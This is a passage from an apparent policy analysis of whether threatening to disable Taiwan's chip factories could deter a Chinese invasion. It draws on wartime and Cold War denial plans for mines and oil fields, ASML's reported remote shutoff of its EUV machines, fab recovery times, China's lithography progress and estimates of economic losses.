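Other small states had assets that Germany wanted. Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's economic plan, valued the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia. But Nickels argues that Hitler wanted above all to destroy the Czechoslovak state and would have been happy to see the factory go with it, so a threat to wreck it would have had little effect on him. Sacks and Cliff make the same objection about China and the fabs. Switzerland announced that it would destroy its main transport links if invaded, and Nickels thinks this may have helped to delay an attack. In April 1943 the Swedish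 company SKF, which made the best ball bearings in the world, completed a plan to destroy its own plant. Sweden never announced the plan, which Nickels considers a missed chance to deter Germany.

Nobody carried out the Swedish plans, so they offer no evidence of how fast the mines would have recovered. Wrecking the power stations would have stopped production quickly, but the ore would still have been there, and Germany could presumably have built new stations.

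### Oil in the Dutch East Indies

Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off its supply. Japan had stored enough oil for perhaps two years, or less if it fought a major war. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced more oil than Japan consumed.

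Dutch authorities had prepared to demolish the wells, storage tanks and refineries, and Japan's planners knew this and took it into account. At the conference with the emperor on November 5, 1941, they estimated that Japan would get only about 300,000 kiloliters, or two million barrels, from the captured southern territories in the first year of war. They expected output to rise steeply after that as engineers repaired the damage.

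Japan attacked anyway. Its leaders did not need the oil fields intact on the first day, as long as they could get them working before the stockpile ran out. The embargo had also made waiting worse, because each month without a war used up oil that Japan could not replace. The earlier deterrence calculation gave waiting a value of zero, but for Japan in late 1941 the value was far below zero. The Dutch denial plan therefore failed to deter Japan, even though Japan fully believed it. McKinney's warning about export controls is similar, since a country that can no longer buy something it needs has less to lose by trying to take it. But the embargo on Japan covered a fuel that its whole economy and navy ran on, while China can make most kinds of chips itself.

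The island of Tarakan, off Borneo, was among the first Dutch oil centers to fall. The Dutch commander ordered his men to destroy the oil installations when the Japanese invasion fleet came into sight on January 10, 1942, and he surrendered two days later. A coastal battery that had not heard about the surrender then sank two Japanese minesweepers. Japanese troops killed more than 200 captured Dutch gunners in revenge for the ships and not, as far as anyone knows, for the oil wells.

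Japan then tried to prevent the next demolition, at Balikpapan, a refinery town farther down the coast. It sent two Dutch captives there from Tarakan by boat with a message that its forces would kill the Dutch in the town if they destroyed the installations. The garrison commander refused to spare the installations, and the demolition went ahead before Japanese troops landed on the night of January 23. A month later, the occupiers murdered about 80 Dutch soldiers and civilians.

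The Japanese threat failed at Balikpapan, but it shows that an invader can answer a threat to destroy facilities with one of its own. Such a threat could make engineers or officers hesitate even if their government was determined to go ahead, particularly if they or their families expected to live under the occupation. An automatic or remote shutdown would reduce this problem because nobody at the site would have to act, but an occupier could still punish people there afterwards.

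Japan relied on speed at Palembang, in southern Sumatra. The town had two large refineries close together, one owned by Royal Dutch Shell and the other by an American company. On February 14, 1942, more than 300 Japanese paratroopers landed in the area, most of them near the airfield and about 90 near the refineries. They were to hold the sites until a larger force arrived by river the next day.

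Japanese paratroopers got into the Shell refinery at Palembang before the defenders could blow it up. Dutch troops counterattacked and set fire to oil stocks, but most of the plant survived. The defenders had more time at the American refinery and wrecked much of it. The surprise air attack therefore let Japan capture intact roughly half of what it wanted there, even though the defenders had expected an invasion for weeks.

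This is the closest historical test of whether a known denial plan invites a faster seizure. The plan gave Japan a reason to drop troops beside the refineries before its main force could reach them, which is the value of surprise described earlier, though Japan would have wanted the airfield at Palembang early whatever the Dutch planned to do with the refineries. But the plan doesn't seem to have made Japan start the war sooner. Japan's dwindling oil, the weather and American rearmament set that date. The case therefore supports the fear that Chinese commanders would rush the fabs once a war began, but it gives much less support to the fear that a denial threat would cause the war.

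Output recovered quickly. The table gives rounded figures from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied Japan's war economy after its defeat. The figures cover the whole southern area, including British Borneo.

| Year | Oil produced (million barrels) | Share of 1940 output | Shipped to Japan (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 65 | 100% | Not applicable |
| 1942 | 26 | 40% | 10.5 |
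| 1943 | 50 | 76% | 14.5 |
| 1944 | 37 | 57% | 5 |

In 1942 Japan shipped home about five times as much oil from the occupied south as its planners had predicted for the first year. By early 1944 Tarakan's wells, which the Dutch had wrecked, were producing about 350,000 barrels a month. Japan achieved this by sending around 70 percent of its own oil-field workers south, along with drilling equipment. It continued this effort even after May 1942, when an American submarine sank the liner Taiyo Maru, which was carrying hundreds of Japanese technicians to the occupied territories.

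The Dutch demolitions still did Japan considerable harm, as output in 1942 was 39 million barrels below the 1940 level, but sinking tankers did more lasting harm. By 1944 American submarines and aircraft were destroying so many tankers that only about an eighth of the oil produced in the south reached Japan, and shipments stopped almost entirely in 1945. The equivalent for a captured chip factory would be to cut off what it needs from abroad and block its exports, which would work even if the captor had taken the building intact.

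### The secret plan for Middle East oil

American and British planners tried to prepare better than the Dutch had, but they did so in secret. In 1948 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the Allies could not hold the Middle East's oil fields against a determined Soviet attack. The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, then proposed a plan for disabling them in *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948), known as NSC 26. The staff estimated that trained crews with explosives on site could wreck refineries, tanks and loading equipment within hours, but that plugging the wells with concrete would take 30 to 60 days.

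In January 1949, President Truman approved a revised version, the National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948), or NSC 26/2. It allowed demolition only as a last resort. Crews were to store materials in the oil fields in quantities small enough to avoid suspicion, and an American official at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia would check that everything was ready. The United States also opened secret talks with Britain, whose companies and treaties gave it control over much of the region's oil.

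#### The legal objection

The plan meant destroying the main source of income of countries friendly to Washington. NSC 26 pointed out that the United States has no right under international law to enter a friendly country in peacetime and destroy or damage its natural resources without its consent. It suggested consulting the governments concerned where conditions were favorable, and said that justice would require Washington to consider compensation. But it left the secretary of state to decide whether to tell King Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia.

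Officials spent several years looking for a legal basis for demolition that did not require telling anyone. The National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953) includes minutes of talks in London in September 1952. Britain's agreements with the oil companies in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar let it take control of their installations in an emergency. The Gulf Oil Company, which owned part of Kuwait's oil, wanted Britain to declare its property "requisitioned for destruction", a phrase with a precedent from the wartime Philippines. The United States had no such power in Saudi Arabia. The negotiators also discussed a letter that officials would hand over only when the demolition order came, promising that the two governments would seek the local rulers' approval.

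The objection in NSC 26 covers peacetime, but the planners intended to act only in a war. They never settled what the law allowed if the host country was still neutral. Britain recognized this problem in Iran, where it might have had to bomb the Abadan refinery while the country was neutral, and it expected the bombing to kill many people. It asked Washington to accept joint responsibility in advance. The State Department replied that a formal agreement was unnecessary, because any such action would be an Allied responsibility under the conditions of the time.

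An American attack on Taiwan's fabs would face the same objection unless Taipei had agreed to it. Washington does not recognize Taiwan as a state, so its lawyers might dispute how far the rule applies, but that argument would not help much in practice if Taiwanese troops were guarding the plants. During the Second World War, Allied troops and oil company staff in Iraq carried out some demolitions but put off others until the enemy was close. By then the Iraqi authorities had placed guards on every installation and were watching the British staff, so the remaining demolitions never took place. Taiwan's defense minister said in 2023 that his forces would not tolerate anyone bombing TSMC, which suggests that an American plan to wait until the last moment could meet the same resistance.

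#### The companies refuse to take responsibility

The plan depended on the oil companies, which knew the installations and had the staff to disable them. Aramco, the American-owned company that held the Saudi oil concession, wrote detailed instructions that people without technical knowledge could follow. It estimated that volunteers could finish the surface demolition in 48 hours, including 24 hours of training. The Bahrain Petroleum Company thought 100 men could do the job there in one or two days.

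None of the four companies would take responsibility for carrying out the demolitions. They feared that the local rulers would cancel their concessions if the plan leaked, and they did not think their contracts let them order employees to do demolition work. The governments decided to ask the employees to volunteer as individuals when the time came. The companies also wanted a military officer present, because they thought property owners had a clearer legal claim to compensation when a field commander gave the order. Britain would not promise compensation in advance.

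Aramco became the company most reluctant to take part. In 1952 it refused to continue planning surface demolition in Saudi Arabia without the Saudi government's knowledge and consent, and asked the American government to remove the explosives and plans from its property. According to the National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), the company was also negotiating with the Saudis over their demand for a larger share of its income, and a leak could have ruined those talks. Officials left the explosives in place because they thought moving them was riskier. By August 1953 nobody could be sure that the Saudi plans were up to date or that enough trained staff were available to carry them out.

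TSMC and ASML might react in much the same way. A company that disables its own machines in a war could face legal claims from shareholders and customers, and would want a government order to protect it. Preparing to do so in peacetime risks harming its relations with China, where TSMC still has customers and a factory in Nanjing. Aramco's experience also suggests that a company willing to plan in general terms may not act when the time comes.

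#### Keeping the secret from the hosts

*Truman OK'd sabotage plot* (Everly and Crumpley, 1996), the Kansas City Star article that made the plan public, includes interviews with several people who had worked on it. Parker Hart, the American consul general at Dhahran, remembered that the Central Intelligence Agency had buried a small quantity of explosives in the desert and then realized that it could not hide large shipments from the Bedouin. But the progress report of March 1953, written after he left, describes enough explosives in three Saudi oil-field magazines to carry out the demolitions in the producing areas and the refinery, so either his memory was incomplete or the problem was solvable.

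Officials worried most about what the host countries would conclude if they found out. NSC 26 treated demolition and plugging as a last resort partly because they might create the impression that the United States intended to abandon the region. In 1950, American military chiefs and civilian officials discussed the plan with the British and came to seriously doubt whether to go ahead, because word would probably get out and damage morale in Iran and elsewhere. A State Department analysis that November observed that the United States would have to work with "the peoples we plan to abandon in war" afterwards. British officials told the Americans in 1952 that Arab countries would not cooperate in defending the region if they knew about plans that assumed it would fall.

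Taiwanese politicians and commentators have reacted to American talk of destroying TSMC much as these officials feared. But Washington could keep its oil plan quiet. Everly and Crumpley reported that the host governments had apparently never learned of it, though Hart suspected that someone had told the Saudis.

Because the plan was secret, it also could not deter the Soviet Union unless Soviet spies had found out about it. It could only limit the damage after an invasion. McKinney and Harris want Beijing to know about the threat to Taiwan's fabs, since the threat cannot deter an invasion otherwise. But making such a threat public alarms a government's friends. American planners kept the oil plan secret because a leak could have lost them Arab cooperation and put the oil companies' concessions at risk.

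It is uncertain whether the Soviet Union ever meant to invade. The historian Ervand Abrahamian, interviewed about the plan by the news site IranWire, thinks Moscow had little interest in the region as long as there were no Western bases in Iran. American officials at the time thought otherwise, having watched the Soviet Union keep troops in northern Iran until 1946.

#### From wrecking the oil to saving it

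American planners chose targets whose destruction would keep an enemy from using or repairing the facilities for 6 to 12 months. British planners intended to destroy as much as they could with airborne demolition teams or bombers. They made no allowance for rebuilding because they expected a retreating Soviet army to destroy whatever was left.

Plugging the wells was meant to preserve the oil. A plugged well could never produce again, but the oil would stay underground until the owners drilled a new well beside it. If the wells were left open, an enemy forced out of the region might set fire to them and waste the reserves, as Iraqi troops did in Kuwait in 1991. NSC 26/2 set plugging aside for further study, mainly because of the time it would take. The Council later added it to the American plans. In August 1953 the State Department proposed removing it from the plans and leaving it to the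 companies, because such a large operation might reveal the whole plan.

The National Security Council's draft policy *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (NSC 176, December 1953) changed the aim. It judged that the Soviet Union probably could not use Middle Eastern oil for military operations outside the region. The priority was therefore to save the oil for the West's later use and to deny it to Soviet forces in the region. Where the United States was responsible, the plans were to include plugging the wells and destroying selected surface facilities. NSC 176 also acknowledged that the United States could no longer prepare properly in Saudi Arabia, because Aramco would not cooperate without Saudi consent, and proposed that the secretary of state seek that consent when appropriate.

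According to IranWire, President Eisenhower approved another version of the plan, NSC 5714, in 1957. It emphasized plugging wells to preserve the oil, and relied on American forces to destroy the facilities by "direct action" if Soviet troops captured them. The local governments still did not know about the plan. In 1955 and 1956, Britain considered using nuclear weapons against Iran's oil facilities, because it had lost its people on the ground when Iran nationalized the industry and had too few aircraft to destroy the facilities with conventional bombs. Everly and Crumpley concluded in 1996 that Washington dropped the oil plan in the early 1950s, but Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group, reports that a version lasted at least until the Kennedy administration.

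The planners' change of mind is relevant to Taiwan because they came to value what would be left after the war. Disabling the fabs in a way engineers could reverse would serve the same purpose as plugging a well.

### What makes a fab different from a well or a mine

Destroying an oil field or a mine leaves the oil or ore in the ground. The British gave up plans to plug the wells in Iraq partly because an enemy could bring drilling equipment from Iran and drill new ones. Iraqi troops set fire to or damaged more than 700 of Kuwait's wells in early 1991, but crews had put out the last fire by November, and with outside help Kuwait was producing about as much as before the war by 1993. A chip factory's value is instead in its machines, its cleanrooms and the experience of its staff, so an enemy who captured a demolished one would gain little more than the site.

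Refineries resemble fabs more closely than mines or oil fields do, because refineries and fabs pack expensive equipment into one place. This makes them easy to wreck and easy to seize, which helps explain why Japan sent paratroopers to the refineries at Palembang but relied on engineers to restore the wells at Tarakan.

The larger difference is dependence on foreign suppliers. Japan already had an oil industry, so it could send its own drilling crews and equipment to the East Indies. Chinese companies also make chips, but they cannot buy EUV machines or all the parts needed to maintain them. A fab might therefore stay out of action for much longer than an oil field after the same damage. If Sacks is right about foreign suppliers, a fab might stop working even without being damaged.

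A concrete plug blocked the Soviet Union and the oil companies equally, and either could have drilled around it. A remote lock or a cutoff of parts could avoid this problem by stopping only the side that captured the factory. That advantage would disappear if Chinese engineers learned to bypass the lock or if fighting damaged the machines.

Oil fields and chip factories both depend on skilled staff. The Middle East plan relied on American and British employees, who would have blown up the installations and then left with the last evacuation. TSMC's engineers in Taiwan are mostly Taiwanese, with homes and families on the island. Leaving would be much harder for them, and those who stayed could face the kind of reprisal that Japan carried out at Balikpapan. Japan could replace the Dutch oilmen with its own because drilling skills transfer fairly well between fields, but few people outside TSMC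 know how to run its most advanced production lines. A captor would need the engineers' cooperation, which gives them some protection but also gives an invader a strong reason to stop them from leaving.

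## How a fab can be disabled and whether a captor could run it

A captured fab would need its engineers, as well as parts and servicing from foreign firms. One of those firms may be able to switch off the fab's most important machines from abroad, so the defenders could stop the fab without explosives. Some officials and scholars argue that a captured fab would stop running even if no one disabled it, which would make a threat to destroy it pointless.

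### The report of a remote shutoff

According to a May 2024 Bloomberg report, republished by TechCentral, ASML can force its EUV machines to shut down through the remote access it uses to maintain them. American officials had privately raised the danger of an attack on Taiwan with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. ASML then reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines, and the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

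Bloomberg attributed all of this to unnamed sources. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Technology minister Wu Cheng-wen publicly agreed that the technology for a remote shutoff exists, but according to Bloomberg he was talking about internet-connected machines in any industry.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| ASML can force EUV machines to shut down remotely | Unnamed people |
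| ASML told the Dutch government so | Two unnamed people |
| The Netherlands simulated an invasion of Taiwan | The same two people |
| Internet-connected chip tools can be stopped remotely | Wu Cheng-wen, publicly |
| An invasion would leave TSMC's factories inoperable | TSMC's chairman Mark Liu, publicly |

Later writers have overstated the story. McKinney wrote that the Dutch government had "exercised using" the switch, but Bloomberg's sources described a study of the risks of an invasion, which may not have included a rehearsal of the shutdown. Pham and Scholten (2026) wrote in *The Chain of Peace* that ASML and TSMC had reportedly developed a kill switch system, but Bloomberg's sources described the switch as a by-product of servicing.

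The reported shutoff covers only EUV machines. Fabs also use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns, and these would keep working, as would the packaging lines. The shutoff would still stop production of new AI chips at 5 nanometers and below, because TSMC prints their finest layers with EUV. Nobody has said publicly how long a captor would need to get around it.

### What a leading fab needs from outside

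ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. The tools also need consumables and software updates, and the market research firm TrendForce doubts that other service companies could fully replace the original makers' software and settings. Bloomberg's sources said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

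ASML in turn depends on its own suppliers. Pham and Scholten's list of inputs to TSMC's most advanced lines includes light-source equipment from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German companies, as well as Japanese specialty chemicals and mostly American design software. They argue that if TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, China would have good reason to seize it. According to Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML has 5,100 suppliers and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components.

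A fab also needs very pure water and uninterrupted electricity. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, its main source of power, so a blockade could stop the fabs before anyone locked a machine. After a conquest, China could restore the power and water and supply many of the chemicals, but ASML's parts and TSMC's engineers would be much harder to replace. The engineers would be even more useful to a captor because TSMC does some of the routine maintenance on its EUV machines under a joint service arrangement with ASML.

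### How quickly fabs recover from accidents

Earthquakes, power cuts and a computer virus have all stopped leading chip factories, and the recovery times varied from days to weeks.

| Event | What failed | Time to recover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | Power to the Hsinchu fabs, some equipment | One to two weeks | Several hundred million dollars across the Hsinchu science park |
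| Virus at TSMC, August 2018 | Software on the tools | Three days | About $85 million |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | Power to Samsung's Austin fab | About six weeks | $270 million to $360 million |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Some tools and unfinished wafers | Three days | About $92 million after insurance |

The April 2024 earthquake was Taiwan's strongest since 1999. TSMC evacuated some plants and halted production, Fortune (2024) reported. More than 70 percent of its tools were running again within 10 hours, and more than 80 percent in its newest fabs, according to Chen and Lin in the trade paper DIGITIMES. The rest were running before the end of the third day, and the EUV machines were undamaged, TrendForce reported. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 struck closer to TSMC's most advanced fabs and contributed to larger losses. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage and had normal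 power and water, but it had to scrap unfinished wafers. Its annual report lists earthquake losses of NT$5.3 billion, or about $160 million, for the first quarter of 2025, compared with NT$3 billion for the April 2024 earthquake.

Losing power did more damage than an earthquake. TSMC's plants kept their electricity during the 2024 earthquake and recovered in three days. Samsung had warning of the power cut in Texas and could shut down its plant in an orderly way, but it still needed about six weeks to recover. Without power, a cleanroom loses control of its air, temperature and humidity, and engineers have to clean and recheck the machines before they can trust the output.

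The 2018 virus is the closest parallel to a remote lock, since the machines were intact but unusable. TSMC had installed a new tool without properly checking it for malware, and the infection spread to several fabs. The company fixed the problem in three days because it had its own engineers and its suppliers' help. A captor might have neither, so these recovery times are probably close to the fastest it could achieve.

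### What happened when suppliers left a Chinese fab

The closest case of a fab losing its foreign suppliers is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company that was starting to make memory chips. The American memory maker Micron accused it of using stolen technology, and the US government banned exports to it in October 2018. An American court acquitted the company in 2024. Jinhua had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) reported that staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day the ban was announced, and that KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers.

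Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, had sent about 300 engineers, and more than 200 soon went home. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that production would halt by March 2019, about five months after the ban, as imported materials ran out. This suggests that a cutoff can stop a fab without sabotage. But Jinhua was a new plant still learning from UMC. TSMC's fabs have far more in-house expertise, so a captor who won the staff's cooperation might keep them running longer.

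In 2026 the US Congress has been debating a larger cutoff, the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing tools in China's advanced fabs. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the affected tools to be inoperable within a year. ChinaTalk itself thinks Chinese fabs would not shut down, because most of the service engineers are local and would stay on at higher salaries, and Chinese firms could supply some of the parts. It thinks lithography is the exception, because losing ASML's machines might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

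A captured fab in Taiwan would be worse off than these Chinese fabs. Its service engineers are presumably mostly Taiwanese and might flee or refuse to work, and its most important machines are a type no Chinese fab has operated.

### Whether Chinese engineers would adapt

McKinney replies that all this only delays China, because Chinese engineers have adapted before, when they made advanced chips with DUV machines. The Chinese foundry SMIC has since gone further, using only DUV to make a Huawei phone processor on its newest process, as TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found by taking the chip apart. TechInsights also concluded that the process would not suit AI chips for data centers, because too few of those much larger chips would work. So Chinese engineers have adapted, but so far not well enough to match TSMC on data center chips, which matter most for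 AI.

A captor could also strip some captured machines to repair others. China already does this on a small scale. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation, says the state's EUV project salvages parts from older machines and buys others through middlemen.

How many captured machines China could keep running with salvaged parts depends on whether the same part fails in each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China captured 100 EUV machines with their locks off, and each broke down once a year from the random failure of one of ten irreplaceable parts. Each stripped machine would provide parts for ten repairs, so about 60 machines could still be running after five years. If instead the same part wore out in every machine after a year of use, China could keep only 20 running for five years, using the other 80 for spares. Only ASML and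 its customers know which case is closer to the truth.

Captured machines would also help a captor build copies. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, opposes the MATCH Act on these grounds. ASML has an estimated 350 advanced DUV machines in China, and if it had to abandon them, Chinese toolmakers could take them apart and read the performance data that ASML now keeps to itself. They would learn more from EUV machines left in Taiwan, since ASML has never delivered one to China. A remote lock would not prevent this, because engineers can study a machine that doesn't run.

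### China's own lithography in late 2026

China's ability to maintain captured machines depends partly on how close it is to building its own. The most advanced machine it makes is an immersion DUV machine, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had been delivered.

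A later Financial Times report put the 2026 target at 12 machines, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Some prototypes still contain foreign lenses and light sources, and chipmakers are testing the machines on simpler chips. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

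EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. It produced EUV light, but James wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet made a chip. In October the startup Langdao Silex unveiled a separate light source, with a claimed 90 percent domestic parts. Its output was 15 watts, compared with several hundred for ASML's production machines, and *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were futile.

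| Forecaster | Forecast for China |
|---|---|
| Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Commercial-scale immersion DUV in the mid-2030s and EUV in the late 2030s |
| Christophe Fouquet, head of ASML, November 2026 | Advanced chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind because of the lack of EUV |

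Part of the disagreement is about whether success means a prototype or commercial production. ASML shipped its first pre-commercial EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers only began commercial production with EUV in 2019. If China took the same 13 years from its 2025 prototype, it would finish in 2038, though it has ASML's example to follow and heavy state support. Fouquet has a commercial reason to oppose tighter controls. 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026) summarizes the same interview, in which he argued that restricting technology too much pushes Chinese companies to develop their own.

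China's weakness in EUV makes a captured fab harder to keep running, since China can't make many of the parts that wear out. It also makes the fab more valuable to China if it can be kept running. A 2-nanometer fab that restarted after five idle years would be out of date by Taiwan's standards, but still better than anything China is likely to have built for itself by then.

### Delay matters more than whether the fab ever runs

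Both sides of the redundancy argument could be right about the engineering, since captured fabs might stop within months, as Taiwan's security chief and Sacks expected, and run again years later, as McKinney expects. Whether this deters Beijing depends on how long it thinks the fabs would be stopped.

In the first row of the earlier deterrence table, China's political gain was 60, working fabs were worth 40, and the war cost 80. China therefore invades only if it expects more than 20 units from the fabs. Suppose Beijing is certain its engineers can restart the fabs, but the fabs lose a quarter of their value for each year they stand idle. An invasion is then worthwhile only if the restart takes less than about 2.4 years. If Beijing sees only a 60 percent chance of ever restarting them, the restart must take less than eight months. But if the fabs lose only a tenth of their value each year,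 because China has nothing comparable of its own, and a restart is certain, it could take up to about six and a half years.

A threat to disable the fabs therefore adds nothing if Beijing already expects a long delay. If Chinese leaders are more optimistic than foreign engineers, the threat can still lengthen the delay they expect or make a restart look less likely. McKinney also objects that telling Beijing the fabs would stop anyway does not present it with a certain long-term loss. Foreign governments that need the chips would also be tempted to end a cutoff.

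### Cut cables and stolen keys

A remote lock works only if the command arrives. McKinney feared that cables could be cut, partly because Chinese ships had already cut the two cables to Taiwan's outlying Matsu islands, supposedly by accident. He thought Taiwan's satellite service would be easy to jam because its satellites can't pass signals to one another. ASML could send the command before the cables were cut, but it would then have to act on a warning that might be false.

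Alternatively, a machine could lock itself after a set time without contact with its maker, so cutting the cables would trigger the lock. Nobody has reported that ASML's machines work this way. An ordinary outage could also trigger the lock, but designers could avoid this by setting a delay of a few weeks. All 15 cables are very unlikely to fail by accident for that long, and a captor would gain little from running the machines for a few weeks because a chip takes months to make.

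Remote control also creates a risk that explosives do not, because anyone who stole ASML's access could stop the fabs in peacetime. China might want to do this if it aimed to cut off American AI companies rather than capture the factories. The shutdown would leave no wreckage and could be hard to trace. McKinney is right that a remote shutdown is harder to set off by accident than explosives, but the 2018 virus showed that malicious code can stop TSMC's fabs even when nobody has targeted them.

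### Reversible shutdown against demolition

A reversible shutdown is the easier threat to believe. The table compares how three methods would turn out, judging by the recoveries above.

| Outcome | Remote lock | Evacuating the engineers | Demolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning was false | Days of lost output | Days to weeks of lost output | Years of lost output |
| Taiwan holds out | Fabs restart once power and staff are back | Fabs restart when the engineers return | Taiwan has to rebuild |
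| China keeps the island | China can study the machines and try to bypass the lock | China has working machines but few people who can run them | China gets little beyond the site |

Rebuilding demolished fabs would take years even if every supplier helped. If Taiwan lost 100 EUV machines, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for about a year and a half, since the company expects to deliver about 65 in total in 2026. At more than €200 million each, they would cost over €20 billion. Other customers would be competing for the same machines, probably more fiercely than before, since every government would want its own fabs. Taiwan would also have to rebuild the cleanrooms and replace the rest of the equipment.

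A remote lock is only reversible for a while. If the power failed and the staff left, a locked fab would deteriorate like any other idle plant, and after years of occupation its owner might have to replace much of it anyway. The planners who wanted to plug Middle Eastern oil wells did not face this problem, because oil left underground does not deteriorate.

The main argument for demolition is that if China wins, it can study a locked machine, strip it for parts or perhaps unlock it. Beijing might also hope to bargain for the key, since ASML's customers would want chips and the Dutch government would come under pressure to settle. Beijing could therefore regard a lock as a delay it could end by making concessions, even if its engineers never broke it.

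Combining a lock with evacuating engineers would lengthen that delay without destroying anything. China would then have to replace ASML's parts and TSMC's knowledge at the same time, and Taiwan could still undo both measures if it held out. The plan would fail if the engineers could not get out in time.

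## Who would lose most if Taiwan's fabs stopped

By every estimate, Taiwan would lose most if its fabs stopped. But deterrence depends more on how China's loss compares with America's. China would probably lose a larger share of its national output, while the United States would lose far more of its new AI chips.

### Taiwan's share of the world's chips

The best-known figure, that Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced chips, comes from a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, and the Boston Consulting Group. The study found that Taiwan had 92 percent of the factory capacity for chips below 10 nanometers and South Korea had 8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem*. Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* still repeated the figure in 2024.

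The figure is now out of date. Bloomberg Economics (2026), using capacity data from 2024, puts Taiwan's share at 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips (the kind that compute rather than store data) and 31 percent of less advanced ones. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a new study from the SIA and Boston Consulting Group (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), forecast that the United States would go from none of the world's capacity below 10 nanometers in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032. Taiwan would still have 47 percent (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*) and mainland China about 2 percent.

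At Davos in January 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Taiwan makes 97 percent of high-end chips and that losing them would be "an economic apocalypse". Mickle's New York Times article *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* puts industry estimates at 90 percent and calls Bessent's figure a slight overstatement.

The gap between 62 and 90 percent probably comes from different ways of counting. Capacity below 10 nanometers includes Samsung's plants even when they have few customers, while a count of the best chips actually sold leaves most of them out. The higher figure is the better guide for AI. Taiwan matters less for cars and household goods, which mostly use older chips, and China can supply much of its own need for those. In 2022 China had 33 percent of the capacity at 28 nanometers and older, slightly more than Taiwan.

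### The first year

| Estimate | What happens | World output | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey for the SIA, 2022 | Taiwan's chips stop | Not reported | −11% | −16% |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Year-long blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Year-long war between the US and China | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |

The SIA commissioned the McKinsey study after Russia invaded Ukraine, and it stayed confidential until Mickle described it in 2026. The study estimated losses of 2.5 trillion dollars for the United States and 2.8 trillion for China, and predicted the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression.

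Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the world 10.6 trillion dollars. Its earlier estimate, from January 2024, was about 10 trillion, as Taiwan News reported at the time. Its published method starts with the missing chips and assumes that factories cut production in proportion. In the blockade scenario, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60 percent, and output of cars and home electronics falls by 30 percent. Bloomberg then estimates the effect on suppliers, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers, and adds lost trade and a financial shock. In the war scenario, that shock is about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

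McKinsey's estimate of the loss to the United States is more than three times Bloomberg's blockade figure, although missing chips cause most of the damage in both. It is hard to say why without the full McKinsey report. McKinsey may have assumed that whole industries would stop for lack of a few parts. Bloomberg found that a war would cut world output by more than 15 percent if all production that depends on chips halted. Their views on chip stocks make the gap more puzzling, because McKinsey thought many large American technology firms could operate for several months, while Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks.

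Other estimates are lower because they include fewer losses. The research firm Rhodium Group calculated in 2022 that a year-long blockade would cost chip-using industries about 1.6 trillion dollars, not counting the effects on everyone else. The Stimson Center calls that figure conservative. Flournoy warned of a similar cost, two trillion dollars in the first year.

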